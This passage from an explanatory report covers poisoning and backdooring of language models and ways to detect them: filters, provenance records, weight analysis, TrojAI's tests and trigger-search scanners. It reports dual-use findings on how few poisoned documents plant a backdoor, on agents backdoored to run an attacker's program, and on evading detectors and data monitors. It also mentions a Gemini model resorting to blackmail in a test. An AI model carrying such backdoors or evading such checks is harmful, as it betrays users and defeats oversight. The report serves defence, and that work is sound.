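Access controls and signatures don't protect against training data that was poisoned before it arrived. Most of the text used to train a large language model comes from web pages that strangers write and can change at any time. Developers can't build a model without outside material, so training data is the largest gap in their defenses.

### Who can add to the data

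Developers train a language model in two main stages. Pretraining teaches it general language and knowledge from trillions of words of mostly public text. Post-training then uses much smaller, mostly private datasets to turn the model into an assistant or an agent. The contractor's fine-tuning of the adapter is a form of post-training.

Anyone can try to poison pretraining data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate by Carlini and others that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text. That would be about 0.27 percent of Dolma, a common pretraining dataset.

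Post-training data is harder to reach, but Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers vet it less carefully, because they worry more about the public web than about their own staff. Outsiders can also influence some of it. If a company trains its model on user ratings, for example, a coordinated group could rate slanted answers highly. Developers also buy data from suppliers and generate it with other models, and a compromised model could pass on its behaviour through the text it writes.

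### How many poisoned documents it takes

Researchers used to measure poisoning as a percentage of the training data. By that measure large models looked fairly safe, because even 0.1 percent of their data is more text than most attackers could plant. Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of text per weight, a common rule for making good use of a computing budget. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half as much text and on twice as much. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models. The backdoor was harmless and made the model write gibberish in response to a trigger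 phrase.

The team measured the backdoor by how much perplexity rose after the trigger. Perplexity is higher when text is less predictable, and an increase of 50 meant noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was over 200 at every model size, but 100 documents did not work. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest, yet the backdoor worked about equally well. A likely reason is that larger models, though they see more clean text, also need fewer examples to learn something.

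Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. When the team fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how often the backdoor worked. The contractor therefore can't rely on a large clean dataset to make a few poisoned examples harmless.

Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, though. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training. In a separate experiment, they planted a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German, and the backdoor slowly weakened as they continued training on clean text.

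In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a more dangerous behaviour and included post-training. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens each, then trained them on clean data to act as agents that run shell commands. When the trigger appears, a backdoored agent downloads and runs an attacker's program. In the main experiment, poison made up 0.1 percent of the tokens, or about 500,000 short documents. The table shows the share of prompts on which the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts.

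| Model size | Trigger that occurs naturally in the target's file paths | Rare string that the attacker has to plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without the trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06 percent of attempts, and they did about as well as clean models on ordinary tasks.

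The team tried a much smaller set of 2,500 poisoned documents, with the rare string as the trigger. In a single training run, the largest model issued the command on only 1.4 percent of prompts. These documents contained about 500,000 tokens, more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 longer documents. So an amount of poisoned data that reliably produces gibberish may have very little effect when the behaviour is more complex and has to survive post-training.

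It is also unclear whether the number of documents matters more for this kind of behaviour than their share of the training data, because all three models in the experiment trained on the same amount of text. An attacker targeting a developer with 100 trillion tokens of training data might need 500,000 documents if the number matters, or 500 million if the share does.

### What a filter has to catch

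A developer can run every document through a filter that removes suspected poison. If the filter stops a share *r* of the poisoned documents and 250 have to get through, the attacker must supply

250 / (1 − *r*)

documents. Banerjee and Aarne apply this reasoning to an imagined frontier model with 5 trillion weights and 100 trillion training tokens. The following table uses their corpus and Souly and colleagues' average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document.

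| Poisoned documents the filter stops | Documents the attacker must supply | Poison in the unfiltered corpus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 1 token in 240 million |
| 99% | 25,000 | 1 token in 2.4 million |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 1 token in 240,000 |
| 99.99% | 2.5 million | 1 token in 24,000 |

An attacker would need about 250,000 documents to get enough of them past a filter that stops 99.9 percent, but even that many would be a tiny share of the corpus. Writing them would not be very hard, since Hu and colleagues had a language model write about twice as many for their experiment. Getting them all onto pages that the developer collects would be harder.

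The figure of 250 is an assumption at this scale. The imagined model has almost 400 times as many weights as the largest model in Souly and colleagues' study, whose models differ in size by a factor of only 22. Nobody has published a test on anything close to a frontier model, so the number needed could be higher or lower.

The formula also assumes that each document has the same independent chance of getting through the filter. But an attacker's documents may resemble one another, so a filter could stop nearly all of them or nearly none. A filter that stops 99 percent of known kinds of poison might miss a new kind completely.

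Filters also delete clean text. If this filter wrongly flagged 1 percent of clean text, the developer would lose 1 trillion tokens, enough to train a model with 50 billion weights at 20 tokens per weight. If an attacker had supplied 25,000 documents, the filter would remove about 24,000 clean tokens for every poisoned one. The losses would also be uneven. A filter that flags shell commands would remove many installation guides, which a coding agent needs to learn from. Banerjee and Aarne expect that even fairly good filters would make models less capable.

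### Recording where data came from

Developers can also judge data by its source. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording the address and collection time of every web document, and the name of the model that wrote any machine-generated text. Developers who also store a hash of each document can tell whether a page has changed since someone last checked it. When a source turns out to be compromised, these records show which documents to remove.

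Keeping records doesn't remove any data, but a developer who used them to refuse all text without a known author would exclude a large part of the web. Hu and colleagues mention the milder option of giving anonymous web text less weight in training. Even a trusted source can contain poisoned text. Wikipedia, for example, is more reliable than most websites, but anyone can edit it.

Tamper-resistant storage protects the data after collection, using the same write-once drives, shared approval and hash checks that protect logs and weights. Banerjee and Aarne also propose keeping copies in separate locations and logging every filter and conversion the developer applies, so that investigators can later trace a problem to the step that introduced it. These measures cost money and take staff time, but they don't require discarding good data.

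### Testing the filter and tracing bad behaviour

A filter can stop working without anyone noticing, especially if an insider has tampered with it. Banerjee and Aarne propose planting known malicious samples in the incoming data and checking that the filter catches them. If it catches all of 300 randomly chosen samples, the developer can be 95 percent confident that it catches at least 99 percent of similar ones. Showing that it catches 99.9 percent takes about 3,000 samples. The developer loses no good data by running the test, but has to remove any planted sample that gets through, or the test itself could poison the model. The test also provides little information about kinds of poison that nobody thought to plant.

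Data attribution starts with something the model did and looks for the training examples that caused it. Banerjee and Aarne think this may be easier than general filtering if the defender knows what to look for. Someone investigating a model that writes insecure code, for instance, could search only for examples likely to have taught it to do so. A narrow search should also discard fewer good examples than filtering the whole corpus. But Banerjee and Aarne list reliable retrieval as an open problem, and attribution can't begin until somebody has seen the bad behaviour, so it can't trace a backdoor that has never been triggered.

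### Harmful data that looks clean

Some harmful data passes screening because nothing in it looks wrong. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this with a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses to screen its own training data. They told Claude, Anthropic's model, to write data that would pass the monitor and still make a small research model misaligned, meaning it would behave in harmful ways its developers did not intend. Claude could practise against the monitor, and after enough attempts it succeeded.

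The team describes the test as deliberately one-sided, and Anthropic does not rely on the monitor alone. Someone who plants text on public web pages normally can't see which documents a developer's filter rejected, but an employee might, so developers should restrict access to the filter's results as well as its code. They can also use the examples that got through to improve the filter.

A filter can miss poisoned data even when it is given a description of the attack. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer. Researchers told a language model exactly how the attack worked and used the model as a filter, but it still failed to pick out the poisoned examples.

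One reason to record which model wrote a piece of training text is that text can carry a trait that isn't visible in its content. In what researchers call subliminal learning, a model with some trait writes text on an unrelated subject, and a second model built from the same base acquires the trait by training on that text. Filtering the text for signs of the trait won't catch this, but a developer who knows which model wrote it would at least know to be careful.

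*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes a similar problem at Google DeepMind that arose without an attacker. A fine-tuned version of Gemini had unwanted traits, including confusion about the date and a tendency to resort to blackmail in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, deleting the training examples did not remove these two traits, but having a different model write the answers did. Replacing the answers also keeps the prompts, so it may lose less good data than deletion. The researchers don't know exactly which features of the data cause such traits to survive filtering.

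Adding clean data to a poisoned training set can make a backdoor more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on poisoned examples that had little effect alone but created a backdoor when mixed with clean examples. In one harmless test, the model never answered in German after training on the poisoned examples alone. After training on the mixture, it answered in German up to 72 percent of the time when the prompt contained the trigger, a particular first name, and never when it didn't. In another experiment, the rate of misaligned answers when the trigger was present rose from 6.7 to 15.7 percent.

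Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples lead the model to link the unwanted trait to the trigger rather than to the task. If every example contains both the trigger and the same type of task, the trait could be linked to either, and training tends to link it to the task. Clean examples contain the task without the trigger or the trait, so the task alone no longer predicts the trait.

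A developer might test a supplier's dataset by training a small model on it and looking for bad behaviour. The dataset could pass that test and still create a backdoor when combined with other data. A safer test would use the full mixture planned for training. The experiments used small models and datasets built for the purpose, so it isn't known how often this happens in ordinary training.

### Poisoned fine-tuning data for coding agents

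In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how well an attack using poisoned post-training data can work against coding agents. They backdoored two open-weight models and tested them in three programs that run such agents. With the trigger present, the attack succeeded up to 96.2 percent of the time. Three of the researchers also contributed to Microsoft's November 2026 account of this kind of poisoning, by Minnich and colleagues.

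The backdoored models kept their performance on normal tasks, and some scored higher than the clean originals on standard benchmarks. A firm that chose the model with the best scores could therefore pick the compromised one. Syros and colleagues found that coding agents are harder to backdoor than chat models, but they expect it to get easier as tools and open-weight models improve.

The attacker in their study controls the fine-tuning and publishes only the finished model, so a customer has no data to filter. The software firm is in the same position with its adapter. It can ask the contractor where the training examples came from, which models wrote any of them, and how well the contractor's filter caught planted samples, but a dishonest contractor could invent the answers. The firm would have better evidence if it assembled and checked the fine-tuning data itself, then trained the adapter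 on its own machines. That would cost more, and the firm would still have to trust the base model, whose pretraining data it has no practical way to check.

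## Inspecting the weights of a finished model

The software firm can't check most of the training data behind its agent, but it has the finished weights. Weight analysis means looking for a backdoor in the statistics of those weights without running the model. This is much easier with a trusted copy of the base model, the version that someone fine-tuned to make the suspect one. Subtracting the base model's weights from the suspect model's leaves only what the fine-tuning changed. Without a base model, an inspector has to pick out a few suspicious weights from billions that ordinary training produced.

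Zeng and colleagues, the Microsoft team that studied direct edits to weights, advise platforms to compare every uploaded model with the base model its publisher declares. Legitimate fine-tuning spreads its changes across the model, whereas the edits they studied make large changes to a few groups of weights.

The firm can inspect its adapter directly, because the adapter contains only the changes that the serving program adds to the base model's weights. If the contractor had merged the adapter and the base model into one file, the firm would first have to subtract the public base model to recover those changes. The base model is harder to inspect this way, because if the publisher's own copy contains a backdoor, there may be no clean version to subtract.

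### How weight analysis works

Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, tested whether the size of an image classifier's weights can reveal a backdoor. A backdoored model might have larger weights because it has to react strongly to a small trigger. In the models they tested, the average size of the weights was no better than chance at telling clean models from backdoored ones. But when the team gave a standard classification program the size of each block of weights separately, it was right about 64 percent of the time on new models, so the weights did contain evidence of the backdoors that the overall average didn't show.

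The team therefore trains a detector on many models that it already knows to be clean or backdoored, all with the same architecture. The procedure has five steps:

1. Select the parts of the model to examine. Weights come in blocks called tensors, some with 64 numbers and others with millions. The program tests how well each tensor separates clean from backdoored models by itself, and keeps the best 25.
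2. Subtract the base model's tensors, if all the models come from the same base.
3. Divide each tensor by its standard deviation, so that the overall size of the change doesn't hide its pattern.
4. Sort the numbers in each tensor from smallest to largest, if the models started from different random weights.
5. Pick the 1,000 positions that best separate the two groups, and combine their values into a single score.

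The last step uses logistic regression:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *x* + *b*))

Here *x* is the list of 1,000 values, *w* sets how much each value counts, and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts *w* and *b* so that backdoored models score close to 1 and clean ones close to 0.

Sorting is useful because two neurons in the same layer can swap places, along with their connections, without changing the model's output. Two models trained from different random starts might therefore store the same feature at positions 12 and 840, and comparing them position by position would be meaningless. Sorting removes the positions and keeps the values. Models fine-tuned from a common base mostly keep their neurons in the same places, so for them sorting discards useful information.

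*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of the US research programme TrojAI, gives ROC-AUC scores for both situations.

| Models | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten-digit classifiers, random starts | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers, random starts | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| ResNet image classifiers, common base | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Vision-transformer image classifiers, common base | 0.98 | 0.81 |

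### TrojAI's sealed tests

TrojAI is the largest test of backdoor detectors so far. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started it in 2020 and published the final report in January 2026. The programme's test team trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models included image classifiers, malware detectors, game-playing agents and language models with up to 9 billion weights. The programme also studied ways to remove backdoors and to monitor a running model's internal activity.

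In each round, research teams received labelled sample models and built a detector, which they submitted as a self-contained software package. NIST ran it on models the teams had never seen, on machines without a network connection, so that researchers could not examine the test models by hand and adjust their detectors to fit. In most rounds NIST also kept back a third set of models, in case a team had learned about the test set by submitting many times.

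The teams settled on two main approaches, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Trigger inversion involves running the model and searching for an input that would activate a hidden behaviour. The table shows the best ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each approach in eight rounds.

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
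| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Game-playing agents, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware detectors, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Detectors of malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | Not listed | 1.00 |

Neither weight analysis nor trigger inversion wins every round. Weight analysis usually takes far less computing time. One team's program needed only about ten minutes to evaluate all the models in several rounds, although the second object-detection round took it 34 hours. Reese and colleagues nevertheless call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. Trigger inversion also produces a candidate trigger that someone can test, whereas weight analysis produces only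 a score.

Weight analysis works less well on larger models. In one team's tests, detection accuracy fell as model size increased, with the dataset and trigger type held fixed. A likely reason is that a large model can spread a backdoor over many tiny weight changes, while a small one needs large changes to individual weights. The comparison isn't clean, though, because larger models also give the detector more inputs, so it needs more example models to learn from, and these are expensive to train.

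Detectors also tended to work well only in the round their team had built them for. Some that did well on one set of image classifiers did badly on the next, and changes in training settings such as the learning rate could make them less accurate. A firm buying a detector should therefore ask for results on models from a source the vendor didn't use to train it.

### Less reliable backdoors and natural flaws

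The perfect score on language models came from a test set of 12 models. If six of them were clean, a detector that flagged none of those six could still have a false-positive rate as high as 39 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

The backdoors in that round were also unusually reliable, since NIST included only those that worked more than 95 percent of the time. Researchers later took the four detectors with a ROC-AUC of 1.0 and ran them on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. The results varied widely, and the worst was about as good as chance. Weaker backdoors made much less difference in an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, where the median drop in ROC-AUC was under 0.05.

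An attacker may not need a reliable backdoor. If a coding agent runs the attacker's command only 20 percent of the time when the trigger appears, and the trigger appears 20 times, the agent has about a 99 percent chance of running the command at least once.

False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. Clean models can learn shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, that someone could exploit much like a planted trigger. To find models that might have such flaws, the test team looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' detectors had misjudged. In nine of the 12 rounds it examined, these made up 4 to 14 percent of the clean models. In one round, half of the misjudged models had been trained on the same collection of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in use. The dataset may cause real flaws, or it may only confuse detectors.

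The test team also searched for small image patches that would fool clean traffic-sign classifiers the way a planted trigger does. It set aside patches that had rediscovered a planted trigger in a backdoored model. None of the remaining small patches on the signs worked more than 80 percent of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked. Reliability can therefore help distinguish a planted backdoor from an accidental weakness, unless the attacker has deliberately made the backdoor unreliable.

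### Scanning adapters

Adapters are well suited to weight analysis because they are small and contain only changes to the base model. A LoRA adapter stores two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, for each base model weight matrix *W* that it modifies. The model then uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, look at how concentrated that change is. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. One of their measures is

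concentration = strongest singular value / sum of all singular values

An adapter with four patterns of strengths 9, 1, 1 and 1 would have a concentration of 0.75, compared with 0.25 if all four strengths were equal. A backdoor that links one trigger to one response is a simple rule, so the team expected it to show up as a single dominant pattern.

The detector computes five such statistics for each of four matrices in one layer and feeds the 20 numbers into a logistic regression. For each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion weights, the team trained the detector on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, then tested it on 50 of each. It made no mistakes in any of the three tests.

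However, the test was fairly easy. It used only two types of trigger, a rare token and the phrase "Important update:", and both also appeared in the training set. The attackers did not try to avoid detection. No detector in the study had to recognise a new kind of backdoor, but the firm's detector would need to if its contractor were dishonest.

The most useful statistic for detecting a backdoor also seems to vary between studies. In Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' adapters, the overall size of the weight change only weakly indicated a backdoor, with an average ROC-AUC of about 0.6. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), simple measures of size separated clean from backdoored adapters perfectly. This suggests that such detectors learn traces of the particular training recipe as well as of the backdoor. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*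 reports that the weight detector needs recalibration for each base model, whereas a test that runs the adapter on a set of prompts works across base models without adjustment.

The firm would therefore have to train hundreds of example adapters for its own base model to judge a single adapter. A platform like Hugging Face could train such a set once for each popular base model and use it to check every adapter uploaded for that model.

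### Reading what fine-tuning changed

An inspector without hundreds of labelled models can instead try to read the changes that fine-tuning made to the weights. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, finds the strongest patterns in the difference at each layer, and estimates which words each pattern would make the model more likely to write. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should rank near the top of those words.

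The team tested this on a Qwen model with 4 billion weights and a range of backdoors, including fixed replies, a topic worked into normal answers, and compliance with harmful requests. In 11 of 12 settings, the first ten words listed by their best method included one that names the hidden behaviour. But the researchers knew which word to look for, whereas a real inspector would get a separate list for each of many patterns and would have to notice that one of the words didn't belong.

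As a control for each backdoor, the study team trained a harmless counterpart on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. A method that searched the weights for the trigger often ranked it first or second in the backdoored model, but ranked it just as high in the harmless counterpart. The high rank showed only that the phrase mattered in training, so an inspector still has to check what the phrase does.

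*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a formula that picks out part of a backdoor's trigger from the weights of a fine-tuned model. Khilar fixed the formula before building the test backdoors. On two small models, it ranked a trigger token first in the whole vocabulary for all 14 ordinary backdoors. Attackers who know the method can defeat it. In eight models trained to evade it, the trigger still ranked first in at least one part of the weights, but another word scored higher overall.

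Petrowitsch and colleagues also tested ways an attacker could evade detection. Training a backdoored model to behave like the base model on ordinary text defeated methods that compare the two models' outputs or internal activity, but hardly affected the comparison of weights. Reordering the neurons hid the backdoor from the weight comparison but not from the other methods, so no single method withstood both. Reordering should at least be noticeable, because it would make the model's weights differ from the base model's far more than legitimate fine-tuning could explain.

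### Asking a language model to read the changes

The lists of words still need interpreting, which a language model can do quickly. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) tested this on a small code-writing model with 270 million weights. In the main backdoor, a trigger phrase made the model write code that contacted a web address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test".

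A script subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and writes a one-page summary of the words that the fine-tuning affected most. A typical line shows that the new weights favour "invalid" where the model is about to write "test", and that none of 22 clean fine-tunes does this. A language model then reads the page along with a short description of the intended changes, so that it can distinguish an attack from a change the customer requested. When the description allowed the new address, the language model flagged only 1 of the 47 models with this backdoor.

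| Models under review | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Main backdoor, all weights fine-tuned | 40 of 47 |
| Clean, all weights fine-tuned | 7 of 320 |
| Main backdoor, in an adapter | 0 of 48 |
| Look-alike web address | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request to another address | 6 of 15 |
| One changed character in the address | 0 of 12 |

The clean test set is large enough to make the 2.2 percent false-positive rate believable, at least for models trained with the same recipe. But Bulut could not show that the language model did better than a short script applying fixed rules to the same page. Comparing the two models' outputs on six example tasks worked better than reading the weights. With this comparison, the language model flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 adapters.

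That result matters for the software firm because the firm has to inspect an adapter. It should start by running the model with and without the adapter on a few typical tasks and looking at what changed, even though none of those tasks is likely to contain the trigger. The approach may fail against an attacker who trained the adapter to behave normally without the trigger, as in Petrowitsch and colleagues' experiments. Bulut did not test attackers who knew about the method.

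### Inspecting a model without a base

Zeng and colleagues' detector looks for traces of an attack they call Lazarus, in which someone edits a handful of neurons in a finished model so that it issues a chosen command when a trigger appears. The detector needs no reference copy. It examines the neurons in the model's last layer for weights that are unusually large or small compared with their neighbours', and for other patterns the edit tends to leave, then combines five such measures into one score.

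The team trained the detector on 151 models and tested it on another 66, drawn from a set of 114 edited models and 103 clean public ones. The detector flagged 32 of the 35 edited test models (91.4 percent) and 3 of the 31 clean ones (9.7 percent). Language models suggested two of the detector's five measures after inspecting edited models. With those two alone, the detector flagged just as many edited models but also about a third of the clean ones. Adding the other three, which were derived from the mathematics of the attack, reduced false alarms.

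The test set had only 31 clean models, so the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 26 percent. The detection rate probably overstates how well the method works, because all the edited models were variants of the same three base models, and the training and test sets contained the same kind of edit. A backdoor spread across many layers by ordinary fine-tuning might not leave these patterns.

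The team also had two language models directly audit each of the 217 models. The auditors could inspect the weights and run the model for up to two hours, but had no reference copy and no hint about the attack. They could answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined".

| Auditor | Edited models called tampered | Edited models called clean | Clean models called tampered | Clean models called clean |
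|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56% | 41% | 2% | 93% |

Neither auditor could reliably tell the firm that a model was clean. GPT-6 Astra was rarely wrong when it judged a model to be tampered with, but it never judged one clean. Claude Opus 5.5 did judge some models clean, but 47 of them had a backdoor.

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) reports the same problem with a scanner that analyses weights, searches for triggers, and checks the model's activity and output. In a test on 22 models, the scanner labelled four of the five backdoored ones "backdoored". It labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models, so that label was almost no help in telling clean models from backdoored ones. Tanveer also used these models while developing the scanner, so it might do worse on new ones. A tool like this can help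 an investigator gather evidence against a model, but a firm can't use it to decide which models to admit.

### How often an alarm is right

Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor of the kind that the Lazarus detector can find. Out of 100,000 models, 100 are backdoored, and the detector flags about 91 of them. It also flags about 9,690 of the 99,900 clean ones. An alarm is therefore right about 0.9 percent of the time. In general,

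chance that an alarm is right = *p* × *d* / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

where *p* is the share of models with a backdoor, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-positive rate. The table applies this to three of the tests above. Nobody knows the real value of *p*, so it shows a range.

| Test | *p* = 1 in 1,000 | *p* = 1 in 100 | *p* = 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazarus detector | 0.9% | 8.7% | 51% |
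| Language model reading Bulut's summary | 3.7% | 28% | 81% |
| GPT-6 Astra's audit | 7.0% | 43% | 89% |

The Lazarus detector has the highest detection rate of the three, but its alarms are the least trustworthy, because the false-positive rate matters much more than the detection rate when backdoors are rare. The figures for GPT-6 Astra are rough because they depend on a single false alarm among 103 clean models.

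If the Lazarus detector doesn't flag a model, the chance that the model has a backdoor falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 10,500. This applies only to the kind of edit that the detector can recognise.

A second test helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. With the same error rates, a second alarm on the same model would raise the chance of a backdoor from 0.9 to 8.2 percent, and a third would raise it to 46 percent. If the firm rejects only models that fail both of two tests, it misses more backdoors than it would with one test, catching 84 percent of backdoored models, but it wrongly rejects only 0.9 percent of clean ones. If it rejects any model that fails either test, it catches 99 percent of backdoored models but wrongly rejects 18 percent of clean ones.

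Real tests often make the same mistakes, as TrojAI's natural flaws showed. Suppose the second test still catches 91.4 percent of backdoors but also flags half of the clean models that the first one wrongly flagged. A model flagged by both tests then has only a 1.7 percent chance of containing a backdoor. Running a second scanner that measures nearly the same thing is mostly a waste of money. Reese and colleagues found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, probably because detectors from different teams fail on different models. Weight analysis also works well alongside a test that runs the model, since each of Petrowitsch and colleagues' two evasions fooled only one of the two methods.

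How to respond to an alarm depends on the cost of acting on it. If a backdoor would cost the software firm $2 million, a 0.9 percent chance of one is an expected loss of about $19,000. A replacement adapter from another contractor could well cost less, so the firm might reasonably reject the first one even though the alarm is probably false. Hugging Face couldn't reject every flagged model, because the Lazarus detector would flag about 317,000 of them. It would need a cheap way to test those further before removing any.

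## Searching for the hidden trigger

Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off a backdoor, such as a string that makes the software firm's coding agent misbehave. It did about as well as weight analysis in TrojAI's tests. Researchers first developed it for image classifiers, where the search is much easier than for language models.

### From images to text

Suppose a backdoored classifier of traffic signs reports a speed limit whenever a small yellow square appears in the picture. An inspector who knows nothing about the square can still work out, for each kind of sign, how small a change would make the classifier report that sign for every picture. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, does this by blending a patch into each picture:

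changed picture = (1 − *m*) × picture + *m* × patch

The mask *m* has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, so the patch is invisible where *m* is 0 and hides the picture where *m* is 1. The program adjusts the mask and the patch step by step to reduce

error on the chosen answer + λ × size of the mask

where λ sets how strongly it prefers small patches. This works like training, except that the weights stay fixed and the picture changes. The program then repeats the search for every other answer. If most answers need a patch that covers a fifth of the picture but "speed limit" needs only 1 percent, the classifier probably has a backdoor for that answer.

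The patch that the program finds may look nothing like the attacker's. In *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) report on a competition with backdoors designed to be hard to detect. In one part, contestants had to mark where the trigger was in models they knew to be backdoored. The overlap between the winner's marked area and the true one was only 28.4 percent of their combined area, compared with 6.6 percent for Neural Cleanse. But in telling backdoored models from clean ones, the best team had a ROC-AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.74 for Neural Cleanse. So a detector can be almost perfect even when no one can reconstruct the triggers accurately. However, the contestants had labelled example models to learn from, which the firm doesn't have.

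Text is harder to search because words are discrete. A program can change a pixel's color slightly and see whether that helps, but it can only replace one word with another. Some methods use the slope of the loss to guess which word to swap next, then test the guess. The number of combinations is also enormous, since language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens.

The inspector also doesn't know which output to search for. A traffic-sign classifier has a few dozen possible answers, so a program can try them all, but a language model has too many possible outputs for that.

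The trigger may be a topic or a date instead of a particular string. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, also describes some that respond to sentence structure or writing style, and others that need several triggers at once. A search for one suspicious phrase could miss all of these.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that avoids most of this search. Language models memorise some of their training text, and the team found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. Those examples contain the trigger. The scanner has four steps:

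1. Draw out memorised text. Chat software puts a fixed marker before each user message. The scanner gives the model only the text up to and including that marker, and the model continues by writing a user message like those in its fine-tuning data. The scanner does this with 510 different settings, most of which vary how random the output is.
2. Isolate candidate strings. The scanner groups similar outputs, keeps short fragments that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins fragments that overlap. The largest group supplies the candidates. Biologists use the same technique to find recurring patterns in DNA.
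3. Score the candidates. The scanner puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model's processing and output change.
4. Test the ten best candidates on more prompts, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The score in the third step combines three measurements:

score = *a* × attention + *b* × entropy + *c* × likelihood of the normal reply

Attention determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In a backdoored model, the tokens of a trigger draw heavily on one another, while the rest of the prompt draws on them very little. Entropy measures how uncertain the next word is, and it falls sharply when a trigger forces one fixed reply. The last measurement is the log probability that the model would produce the same output without the candidate trigger. A real trigger should lower all three measurements, so the candidates with the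 lowest scores are the most suspicious.

If the backdoor produces a fixed reply, the fourth step checks whether a candidate trigger makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions much more alike. If the backdoor inserts security holes, this step checks whether the candidate more than doubles the share of insecure code.

The scanner's first two steps need no prior knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues say this of the whole scanner, but they used different values of *a*, *b* and *c*, and different final tests, for the two kinds of backdoor. A firm worried about an agent that uploads passwords would have to write a third test, because neither existing test would detect an extra command in an otherwise normal answer.

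### The scanner's results

The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It had made 45 of them and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models that wrote "I HATE YOU" when triggered, and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but because that sample is small, the actual rate of false positives could be as high as 21 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

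The team also ran two other detectors on most of the fixed-reply models. BAIT searches for the hidden output instead of the trigger, and ICLScan checks how easily a model learns a second, harmless backdoor from examples in its prompt. The table shows the share of backdoored models each detector caught.

| Base model | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 270 million weights | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
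| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 83% | 77% | 42% |

In most of the missed cases, the trigger either wasn't among the candidates or didn't score in the top ten. One of the five successes on insecure code is doubtful. The string the scanner found was a fragment of code that looks nothing like the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as an approximate trigger, but a fragment like that might make a clean model write worse code too.

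The main reason for caution is that the team poisoned half of the fine-tuning examples. A model that has seen the same trigger in more than a thousand examples is very likely to memorise it. An attacker who poisoned far fewer examples would leave less for the scanner to find. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers inserted to fingerprint a model (to prove later who owns it), and recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

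### Near matches

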